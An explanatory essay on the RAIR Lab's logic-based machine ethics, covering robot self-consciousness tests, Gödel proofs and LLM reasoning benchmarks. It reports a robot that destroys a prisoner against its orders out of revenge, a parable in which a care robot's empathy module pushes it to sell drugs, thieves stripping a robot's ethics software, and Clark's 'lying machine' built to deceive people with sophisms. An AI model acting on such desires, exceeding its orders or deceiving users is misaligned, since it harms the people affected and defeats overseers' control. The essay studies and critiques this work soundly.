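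The hardest part of the task is for a robot to recognise that the voice it hears is its own. The simulation skipped this step. The program gave R3 a formula stating that it had spoken, and the tester typed the question again. The physical robot did hear itself, but Bringsjord and colleagues don't explain how it distinguished its own voice from another Nao's. The two muted robots provide no check on this, because if they had mistaken R3's voice for their own and "proved" that they had taken placebos, nobody would have heard them say so. Playing R3's recorded voice to a robot that could speak but had stayed silent would have been a better test.

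The printed proof also has a gap. The new fact is about "I", while the tester's question is about "R3". Bringsjord and colleagues count it as a strength of their logic that a first-person belief does not by itself imply anything about an agent under another name. The proof therefore needs the premise "I am R3", which is missing from their list. The program must have connected "I" with "R3" somehow, but a test of self-consciousness ought to show how.

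The demonstration shows that a robot can update its knowledge after its own action and prove something new from it. Bringsjord and colleagues go further and treat passing such tests as a requirement for moral competence, since a robot that says "I am not to blame" needs some representation of itself. That is plausible, but no robot in the test made a moral decision. The researchers acknowledged that they had not yet worked out what role first-person formulas play in moral reasoning.

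### A robot that acts against its own judgement

*Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014) is about akrasia, or weakness of will, which is doing what one believes one ought not to do because one desires it. The researchers say that only persons can suffer from it fully, but that a robot could have a purely "intellectual" version. The robot would need some inner structure. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015), in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, note that people apply the word "autonomous" to everything from purely reactive systems to models of much of human cognition. A purely reactive robot could not be akratic, because it has no beliefs about its duty for a desire to override.

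In the 2014 scenario, Robert, a Nao, has orders to capture and hold any "sparkbot", a kind of enemy robot. Sparkbots have injured Robert in the past, which has left it with a lasting desire to destroy them. Robert captures one, proves to itself that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, and destroys it anyway. The definition has eight conditions, which Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce in their slides:

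| Condition | Robert's case |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent believes it ought to do a certain act. | Robert believes it ought to hold the sparkbot unharmed. |
| 2. It desires to do a forbidden act. | It wants to destroy the sparkbot. |
| 3. Doing the forbidden act rules out the obligatory one. | It cannot hold the sparkbot unharmed after destroying it. |
| 4. The agent knows this. | Robert knows this. |
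| 5. At the time of acting, the desire overrides the belief. | The desire for revenge wins. |
| 6. The agent does the forbidden act. | Robert destroys the sparkbot. |
| 7. It does so because of the desire. | Without the desire, Robert would have obeyed its orders. |
| 8. Later, it believes it should have done the obligatory act. | The story ends before this point. |

Condition 8 is a minimal form of regret. In *Two Varieties of Akrasia*, Thero (2024) explains that one might include it because someone who never regrets such acts may have a vice rather than a weak will. Thero, a co-author of the 2014 paper, leaves the condition out of his own core definition because he wants to explain what goes wrong up to the moment of action. He also distinguishes "Greek" akrasia, in which desire clouds the agent's belief about what it ought to do, from "Augustinian" akrasia, in which the agent still believes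 the act is wrong but does it anyway, as Augustine did when he stole pears as a boy. The lab modelled the Augustinian kind.

Most of the conditions translate directly into DCEC. Condition 5 becomes the statement that Robert intends the forbidden act and does not intend the obligatory one. The researchers admit that this version is purely mechanical and leaves out the surge of emotion people feel when they give in. Condition 7 becomes the claim that one can derive Robert's destruction of the sparkbot from the premises when they include the desire, but not when they omit it.

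A robot can end up with a weak will without anyone programming it deliberately. Robert began as a rescue robot with a self-defence module, and its handlers later added a module for managing prisoners. Each module had seemed safe when they checked it alone, but the combination caused trouble. An engineer might call this a software conflict, and the talk of temptation adds little to that diagnosis. But engineers can use the definition of a weak will to look for conflicts in which the robot's own knowledge implies that its planned act is wrong.

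A monitor that waited for all eight conditions to be met would respond too late to prevent the damage, since the last is met only afterward. The RAIR Lab therefore combined the definition with reasoning about hypothetical cases. Before acting, the robot checks whether hurting the prisoner would be an akratic act.

The researchers demonstrated the scenario with real robots and used an early version of ShadowProver for the reasoning. In a second sequence, Robert has the same desire but does not act on it, because the lab's layered ethical system controls its actions. The demonstration shows that the formulas can drive a robot's behaviour, but it is not evidence that robots develop grudges, because the researchers assumed that Robert's injuries had produced the desire for revenge.

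The slides by Bringsjord and Giancola also include a demonstration by the lab's researcher Atriya Sen, in which a Nao dives to save a figure called Bert. The Nao reasons from the premises that not diving has a payoff below some threshold, that diving has a payoff above it, and that it has no obligation to dive. It concludes that diving would be supererogatory, then intends to dive, and does. The step from judging an act heroic to intending it is automatic, so this robot is no freer to decline a heroic act than to neglect a duty.

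### Ethics below the other software

Robert resists temptation only while the ethical system is in control. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue that the lab's "ethical substrate" should be part of the operating system. There it would sit between a robot's sensors and motors and all higher-level software, and would check every action and, ideally, every new module.

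They argue partly through parables. In one, set in 2084, a health company removes its robots' expensive ethical controls, then buys an empathy module for the robots that care for dying patients. One robot looks after a father who has at most three months to live and whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. The robot comes across an old television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. The empathy module determines that this is the right thing to do and instructs the robot to do the same.

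Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turn a similar case into formulas. Their robot has an empathy module and a module for gathering information, and the premises are roughly these:

- The robot must take care of the patient's needs (from the empathy module).
- The patient needs money, and the robot has no other legal way to get any (from the information module).
- Taking care of a patient who needs money means giving him money, and to give money the robot must have some.
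- To have money, the robot must either sell drugs or do some other legal activity.
- Selling drugs is illegal.
- The robot must not do anything illegal.

Together, these imply that the robot must sell drugs and must not sell them. An ordinary theorem prover found the contradiction, although each module had passed a separate check.

The example supports checking modules together, but it does not show that the check belongs in the operating system, since a program at any level could run the same proof from the same premises. The separate checks also omit both the other module and the robot's general ban on illegal acts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking the modules together. As printed, the robot's background knowledge and the information module already imply an illegal act, so adding the ban to that module's separate check would have exposed the problem.

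The substrate also does not solve the parable in general. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention in a footnote that the empathy module might invent an equally addictive drug that no law covers yet. The premise that selling the drug is illegal would then be false, the contradiction would disappear, and the substrate would let the robot sell it.

When the substrate finds a contradiction, it can reject the new module or repair the premises. One suggested repair is to make the fewest changes that restore consistency. By that measure, deleting the ban on illegal acts is as good as deleting the duty to look after the patient. A safe repair method would also have to rank the premises or prevent some from being deleted.

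Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a different parable to argue for building ethical controls into a robot's operating system. In it, terrorists steal a NATO robot and discard the ethical software that runs above its operating system. They compare such software to a car's speed limiter, which owners can often disable without making the car harder to drive. If the robot could not run without its ethical software, thieves would find that software much harder to remove. This is a good reason to prefer low-level controls, but it does not show that they are sufficient, because well-funded thieves who have the machine could install another operating system.

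The lab had not built such a substrate when the chapter appeared, and it had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. Its layered system worked with DIARC, robot software from Scheutz's laboratory that called on the ethical layers only when a situation seemed ethically charged. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that this does not meet their own requirement. They also wanted a mathematical proof that the substrate's code was correct, but very few people had the training to produce one. Govindarajulu's doctoral work explored addressing this shortage with computer games in which players unknowingly prove things about programs.

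### Stories of betrayal and the Lovelace Test

Well before the robot experiments, Bringsjord had asked what a machine's performance proves about its mind. In the late 1990s he and David Ferrucci, who later led IBM's Watson project, built BRUTUS, a program that writes very short stories about betrayal. They described it in their book *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity* (2000).

BRUTUS starts from a formal definition of betrayal. In outline, the victim wants something to happen. The betrayer believes this and believes that the victim expects his help, but intends that it should not happen. In the best-known story, a professor promises to approve a student's thesis and then refuses at the defence. The program picks characters and a setting that fit the definition, generates a plot by simulating the characters pursuing their goals, arranges the plot with a story grammar, and turns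 the story into English. Its developers also gave it stock phrases and associations that make the prose sound literary.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci denied that BRUTUS was creative in the way a human author is. They had worked out what makes a betrayal story interesting and written it into the program, so the stories were good largely because of their own work. They also argued that a real novelist imagines what it is like to be a character, which they thought no computer could do. The lab has remained modest about later programs. The RAIR Lab's list includes a 2015 chapter on the music system Handle, and the chapter's title puts the system's creativity at the "trickery" level.

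Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a stricter standard in 2001. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if:

1. it produces some output, such as a story;
2. the output is not a hardware fluke but comes from a process that the machine can repeat;
3. its designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

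BRUTUS fails the third condition because Bringsjord and Ferrucci could explain how each story came about.

Whether today's large language models pass depends on what counts as an explanation. Their developers can record every calculation that leads to a story, and can repeat the calculations by fixing the random choices. If such a record counts as an explanation, the models fail, as would every other program on an ordinary computer. But a record of billions of multiplications doesn't explain why the professor in the story breaks his promise. If the developers have to explain that, they often can't, and the models pass.

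One objection to the test is that, on the second reading, a language model's strange mistake in arithmetic also passes, since it can be as hard to explain as the model's best poem. The test does not require the output to be good or even new. It also makes creativity depend on what other people know, because a model could stop being creative without changing if researchers found a better way to read a network's activations. In 2014 the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed a version that avoids this problem, in which a human judge sets constraints for a story or picture and the machine has to meet them. But that version measures skill and no longer addresses Lovelace's doubt about whether the machine originated anything.

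A machine that passed the original test would also be poorly suited to the lab's ethical method, which depends on overseers being able to follow the machine's reasoning. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu discussed this conflict in a 2018 chapter on whether autonomous and creative machines are intrinsically untrustworthy.

### The lying machine

Micah Clark, who later took over from Bello as the navy's overseer of the moral competence project, built a "lying machine" designed to deceive people. Clark (2011), in *Mendacity and deception*, describes how it uses sophisms, arguments that seem reasonable but are not, and exploits the shared conventions by which people expect one another to speak sincerely. An earlier paper, *Persuasion technology through mechanical sophistry* (2008), explains that the machine's arguments work because people are prone to cognitive illusions, errors of reasoning that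 feel correct.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird studied a good example. Suppose that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
- If there is not a king in the hand, there is an ace.

Most people wrongly conclude that there is an ace. One of the two statements is false, and an "if … then" statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So whichever statement is false, there is no ace. A sophist could argue that there is an ace whether or not there is a king, but that argument relies on both statements being true.

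Clark's machine keeps its own beliefs separate from its beliefs about what its audience believes. It works out what is true by valid reasoning, then looks for an argument, valid or not, that the audience will find credible. Briggs wanted robots to have this kind of theory of mind so that they could recognize dishonest operators, but here the machine is the dishonest party.

In the robot demonstrations, R3 and Robert behaved as they did because of axioms the lab had written. Clark tested the machine's arguments on human subjects, whose reactions the lab could not control. Such a trial needs some subjects who see no argument, because many people would get the card problem wrong without any help. It also needs some who see a valid argument for the correct answer, because people might agree with any confident explanation. One can say that the sophism persuades people by exploiting an illusion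 only if it does better than both controls.

Even a clear success would apply only to problems like this one, where logic determines the right answer and psychologists already know the common mistake. Political and moral disputes rarely have either feature. The 2008 paper acknowledges that the technology could serve good or bad purposes, but says that the researchers approach it for the time being "purely as AI engineers, not ethicists". That is an odd position for a laboratory that wanted every powerful machine to prove its actions permissible, since a lying machine is an obvious candidate for such a check.

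## Arguments about minds, machine learning and the Singularity

Bringsjord has built robots that pass tests of self-consciousness, but he has argued since 1987 that no computer could have a mind like a person's. His doctoral thesis that year, *The Failure of Computationalism*, argued against the view that thinking is a kind of computation. He and his colleagues have also argued that belief in runaway machine intelligence rests on faith, that machine learning is not real learning, and that large language models cannot reason validly. The arguments about minds are hard to test, but there is now plenty of evidence about what language models can do.

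### Whether people are computers

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Whatever an ordinary computer can work out, some Turing machine can work out too. Hypercomputation is information processing beyond that limit. In *Superminds* (2003), Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen, a colleague at Rensselaer, claim that people hypercompute, and that they also have conscious experiences that no theory of information processing can capture. One of their arguments concerns infinity. In outline:

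1. Some mathematicians reason with infinitely long formulas and proofs.
2. An ordinary computer can handle only finite strings of symbols.
3. So some human reasoning is not ordinary computation.

The first premise is the problem. Mathematicians do reason *about* infinitely long formulas, but they do it in articles of finite length, and a program can check such proofs line by line. Bringsjord and Zenzen can reply that the article only describes an infinite thought, but they would then need some evidence of the thought besides the article.

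In 2006 Bringsjord and several colleagues tried a different route, through the "busy beaver" function. Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can leave on a blank tape before it halts. No single Turing machine can calculate Σ(n) for every n, as Tibor Radó proved in 1962. The argument is roughly this:

1. People have found Σ(n) for small values of n.
2. If people can find Σ(n), they can eventually find Σ(n + 1).
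3. So people can find Σ(n) for every n, which no Turing machine can do.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, and the history of the problem gives that premise little support. Researchers had found the correct value of Σ(5), 4,098, by 1989, but nobody proved it until 2024, when an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof. Larger cases may pose a different kind of difficulty. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a machine with 7,910 states and showed that the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot settle whether it halts. People would need new axioms to go further, and nothing guarantees that they would pick true ones.

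Bringsjord and Arkoudas had argued more briefly in 2004 that human minds are hypercomputers because it is mathematically possible that they are. The argument works only if a mind could not have been a different kind of thing from what it is. But on the same assumption, someone who starts from the possibility that minds are ordinary computers can "prove" the opposite.

The logician Martin Davis rejected the idea of hypercomputation in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004). He pointed out that proposed hypercomputers produce uncomputable results because their designers put in uncomputable quantities, such as infinitely precise numbers. He also argued that no one could confirm that a device was hypercomputing by watching it, because an ordinary computer could produce any finite list of outputs. Davis was writing about machines, but his point about outputs also applies to people, since everything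 they have ever written is finite. The case for hypercomputing minds therefore has to rest on something other than their output, though this doesn't show that people are computers.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport notes that no argument that minds are uncomputable has been accepted as widely as mathematicians accept other proofs of uncomputability. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. The lack of acceptance does not refute Bringsjord's argument, but engineers have no reason to treat his conclusion as an established limit.

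Bringsjord also holds that people are not physical. He discussed this in *The Non-Physical Nature of Being*, a May 2024 Mind Matters podcast episode about his chapter "Mathematical Objects Are Non-Physical, So We Are Too". The argument in the title needs another premise, presumably that only something non-physical can understand non-physical objects. One can agree that the number three is not physical and still doubt that premise, because physical brains and computers seem to handle numbers well.

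### A billion dollars for a conscious robot

In a 2007 article, Bringsjord imagines an offer of one billion dollars to build a robot with phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience such as the taste of coffee. The engineer would receive much of the money as soon as they started work in good faith. He says an honest engineer must decline, because programming a property into a robot requires a precise description of it, and nobody has one for felt experience.

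This is persuasive against anyone who plans to write consciousness into a program line by line. But engineers often make things they cannot describe precisely. Language models, for example, learned irony in training without anyone writing down its rules. If consciousness could arise in a similar way, an engineer could produce it without a precise description, but still could not honestly promise it or prove that it was there. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* says that advanced AI systems might be as richly conscious as people within five to thirty years, and that experts do not know whether they will be.

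Bringsjord can deny that machines have minds and still build ethical machines, because his method depends on what a robot can prove and do. For example, a hospital robot can derive that it must not cause pain without being able to feel pain itself. In the October 2024 Mind Matters episode *Consciousness Conundrum*, he distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from "cognitive consciousness", which is structural and includes, for example, having beliefs about one's own perceptions. He thinks engineers can build cognitive consciousness, and he and Govindarajulu have proposed a measure of it called Λ (lambda).

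Bringsjord gives the example of two household robots, one with separate modules for cooking and laundry and the other with one integrated system for both. According to integrated information theory, a rival account of consciousness, the integrated robot is more conscious. Bringsjord says neither is conscious. He also thinks that the engineer Blake Lemoine was mistaken in believing that Google's chatbot had feelings, but that Google should have given him a precise argument before firing him.

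His view of people causes a difficulty for machine ethics. If people hypercompute, some of what they do when they judge right and wrong may be beyond any robot. The RAIR Lab lists a 2022 chapter whose title describes the meaning of ethically charged language as "uncomputable". The 2006 method can still work if the overseers do the judging and the robot only looks for proofs, but a robot that must interpret new situations by itself would face this difficulty.

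### From human-level AI to the Singularity

The Singularity, as Bringsjord uses the term, is the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people, built by slightly less intelligent machines. The statistician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its standard form in 2010, which is roughly:

1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
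2. If so, there will be AI more intelligent than people.
3. If so, there will be AI vastly more intelligent than people.
4. So there will be vastly superhuman AI, unless something prevents it.

Bringsjord criticized belief in the Singularity in two papers from around 2012. In one, he called it "logically brittle". In the other, written with Alexander Bringsjord and Bello, he called it fideistic, meaning that it rests on faith. This paper compares the Singularity with the miracles of Christianity, which are also weighty, unseen and remote in time. A believer could support such a claim by deduction from secure premises or by empirical evidence. The three authors find neither for the Singularity, but they do not conclude that it won't happen.

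They argue against the first premise by asking the reader to suppose that people are hypercomputers, and that both AI and the process of building it are ordinary computation. These suppositions are consistent and imply that AI can never reach the human level, so the premise isn't certain. That is correct, but few beliefs about the future are certain, and reasonable people still hold them. The lab's own scale of belief has several levels below certainty.

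They criticise the later premises, arguing that nobody has explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They don't think greater speed alone would make a machine's intelligence superhuman, and they suspect that believers confuse intelligence with access to a lot of data and processing power. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, replied that a machine able to pass Turing's test would be superhuman in a weak sense if it ran much faster. Psychometric AI suggests another reply. If intelligence is performance on established tests, as the lab proposes, then a machine that beats every person on all of them is more intelligent than people.

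A better objection to the second and third premises concerns the rate of progress. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for rapid self-improvement depends on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. For example, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, smarter researchers may only keep progress steady.

Part of the dispute is therefore empirical, but measuring the share of AI research that AI performs is not enough. AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code without speeding up progress, because experiments, computing power or human decisions held it back. Impressions of speed are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of the time, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools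 are long out of date, so the result is little evidence about current systems. Supporting the argument would require showing that AI makes AI research faster and that the gain grows with each generation. Either finding would also weaken the charge of faith, which was about the evidence available in 2012.

### What counts as learning

In a paper published in 2018, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu, Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel argue that machine-learning machines do not learn. They start from mathematics, where a student who has learned a function f can do three things:

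- understand its definition, which one can test by asking questions about it;
- produce f(x) for any input x;
- prove that those answers are correct.

The researchers treat these as necessary conditions for "real learning". A neural network trained on examples of f typically has no definition of f and produces no proof, so by this standard it has not really learned f. They apply the same argument to every form of machine learning then in use.

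The conclusion follows, but the conditions are too strict for the ordinary meaning of "learning". Information Age opened its report on the paper by observing that pet dogs and even toads learn, and neither can prove anything. Many people also learn to multiply without being able to prove that the method works. *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, an article in an education journal, makes a similar point about the older claim that conditioning is not learning. It says the claim holds only if learning must involve acquiring knowledge, and then only for humans. The researchers' best defence is that they meant learning in the formal sciences, where schools do ask for proofs.

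Bringsjord and his co-authors give the example of a textbook exercise, to prove that 4x − 5 approaches 7 as x approaches 3, and ask what machine-learning machine could do it. A current language model can. The proof takes any ε > 0 and sets δ = ε/4. If x is within δ of 3, then |(4x − 5) − 7| = 4|x − 3| < ε. They could object that the model learned this from text, not from examples of the function, but students also learn such proofs from textbooks.

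### The lab's alternatives

In *The Logicist Manifesto* (2008), Bringsjord argued that logic-based AI should become a field separate from the rest of AI, including neural networks. By 2020 the lab had become more conciliatory. *Learning Ex Nihilo*, by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu, Licato and Michael Giancola, describes how an agent could learn "from nothing" by reasoning about what it perceives, and invites machine-learning researchers to combine their systems with the lab's. For example, someone who sees a dripping umbrella in a hallway can infer that it is raining and that somebody has just come in, without first studying many examples. "From nothing" is an exaggeration, since the inference needs prior knowledge about umbrellas and rain. The proposal explains how an agent extends its knowledge, but not how it gets its first general beliefs.

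John Licato and colleagues at the lab had combined analogy with proof in 2013, in what they call analogico-deductive reasoning. Their program started from the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and produced a proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic of the usual kind leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. The analogy replaces "false" with "unprovable":

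1. Gödel's method yields a sentence G for which arithmetic proves G ↔ ¬Provable(G).
2. Suppose arithmetic proves G. Then it can also prove Provable(G), by checking the proof.
3. By step 1, it can then prove ¬G, which is a contradiction.
4. So if arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove G.

Under an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, the theory doesn't prove ¬G either. The program achieved less than Gödel did, because the researchers gave it the paradox along with the suspicion that it would help, and they used a known lemma for step 1. Members of the lab raised this worry about tailored input themselves.

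### Doubts about language models

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) described tests from August 2023 in which he gave OpenAI's GPT-4 model 21 simple reasoning problems, most of which he had made up. It solved none of them, and its explanations contained errors that he said would convince him a person could not reason, if a person had made them. He thought it implausible that a language model would ever reason like a well-trained engineer, but said that only tests of particular systems could settle the question.

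Bringsjord was less cautious. On 24 October 2023, at an event held by the research agency of the US intelligence services, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023), in *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive “Reasoning” from LLMs*, presented this argument:

1. Today's language models cannot reason validly.
2. Intelligence analysis requires valid reasoning.
3. So today's language models cannot be good intelligence analysts, and they are dangerous assistants to human ones.

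The presenters called the models' failures "totally predictable", given a host of theorems. If they meant results like Church's about the limits of computation, these also apply to theorem provers, and Arkoudas points out that many of those programs still do well on the problems people actually have. The slides also promote the presenters' own software, HyperSlate, as a way to correct or reject a model's reasoning while an analyst works. Another proposal, which draws on Clark's lying machine, is for software to generate sophisms to anticipate an adversary's.

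The first premise was about the models of 2023 and soon stopped being true. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested models from three periods on up to 300 true-or-false problems that take one to three steps of deduction. The problems include irrelevant statements, and their premises contradict everyday facts, so a model cannot rely on knowledge of the world. Guessing would score about 50%.

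| Model | Plain question | Told to reason from facts to conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2023) | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 100% |

*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), an earlier report on the same research, covered models up to August 2024. Its title fairly described 2024, when models improved mainly because they had begun to reason step by step without being asked. The stall ended with models trained to think at length before answering.

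McGinness and Baumgartner also tested systems closer to the lab's preferred approach, in which a small language model translated each problem into a standard form and Z3, a logic solver, worked out the answer. In one version, Z3 tested both the statement and its negation, and if the two results agreed, the language model had to repair its translation. These systems scored between 98% and 100% with about a fifth of the computation that the large model DeepSeek R1 needed. The comparison favours Z3, because these are toy problems that are very easy for a solver.

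A true-or-false answer can also be right for the wrong reason. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) therefore tested three skills separately: judging which conclusions follow, translating English into logical formulas, and building counter-models. GPT-4o scored 86.3% on judging conclusions but only 10% on counter-models, which supports the sceptics' suspicion that it was not working through the logic. OpenAI's o3 scored 98.8% on conclusions, 98.7% on counter-models and 95.3% on translation. Bringsjord's 2023 slides had challenged GPT-4 with a sentence about a "floozerbak" who makes a "bejeeker". *LogicSkills* also used nonsense words, and on average the models did about as well with them as with English.

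Their test covers only a small part of first-order logic, with no operators for belief or duty. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which is closer to the lab's own subject, reports that models mostly follow valid patterns when they reason about obligation and permission, but are inconsistent on some kinds of problem and show human-like biases. In *Can LLMs Reason with Logic?* (2025), Gerber and Eybers gave several models a set of definitions containing an inconsistent concept, and all but two failed. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes many other errors, some of which appear only after a small change in wording. These results are a reason not to trust a model's unchecked reasoning in a hospital, but they don't support the stronger claim that a statistical system cannot reason validly.

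Results in mathematics are stronger evidence against that claim. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small, trusted program checks every step. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learns by searching for proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, together solved problem 728 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced a proof in Lean. This was an early case of AI settling an open problem with little human help.

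Such proofs also meet much of the lab's demand. Nobody has to trust the network that found the proof, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Bringsjord and his colleagues recommended something similar in 2023, when they wanted logic software to correct or reject a model's reasoning. They were right that such a checker is valuable, but they mistakenly took GPT-4's failures as evidence of a lasting limit.

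### Ethics in plain English

Bringsjord and colleagues wrote in 2006 that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not be able to for the foreseeable future, so one could not simply give a robot Asimov's three laws in English and tell it to obey them. This was a common view with a long history. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's *Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Descartes, who thought that machines could never use speech as people do to express their thoughts to others.

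That expectation lasted less than twenty years. People now give language models instructions in ordinary English. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in an August 2026 episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that she never would have dreamed that training on huge amounts of human language and images could lead this far. A model can explain Asimov's laws, apply them to a new case and usually follow them, but this is still well short of the guarantee that the 2006 paper called for. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) also cautions that test scores can vary with the wording of a question and the tools available.

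Language models could also translate an ethical code into logic for a theorem prover, a job that the lab had left to people. The o3 model scored 95.3% on translation, so about one formula in twenty was wrong, even though the sentences were much simpler than a hospital's rules. Across all the models that Rabern and colleagues tested, half of the faulty translations were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. A theorem prover would accept such a formula and reason validly from it. Testing a statement and its negation, as McGinness and Baumgartner did, catches some mistakes but not a consistent rule that forbids the wrong thing, so somebody who understands both the ethics and the logic would still have to read the formulas.
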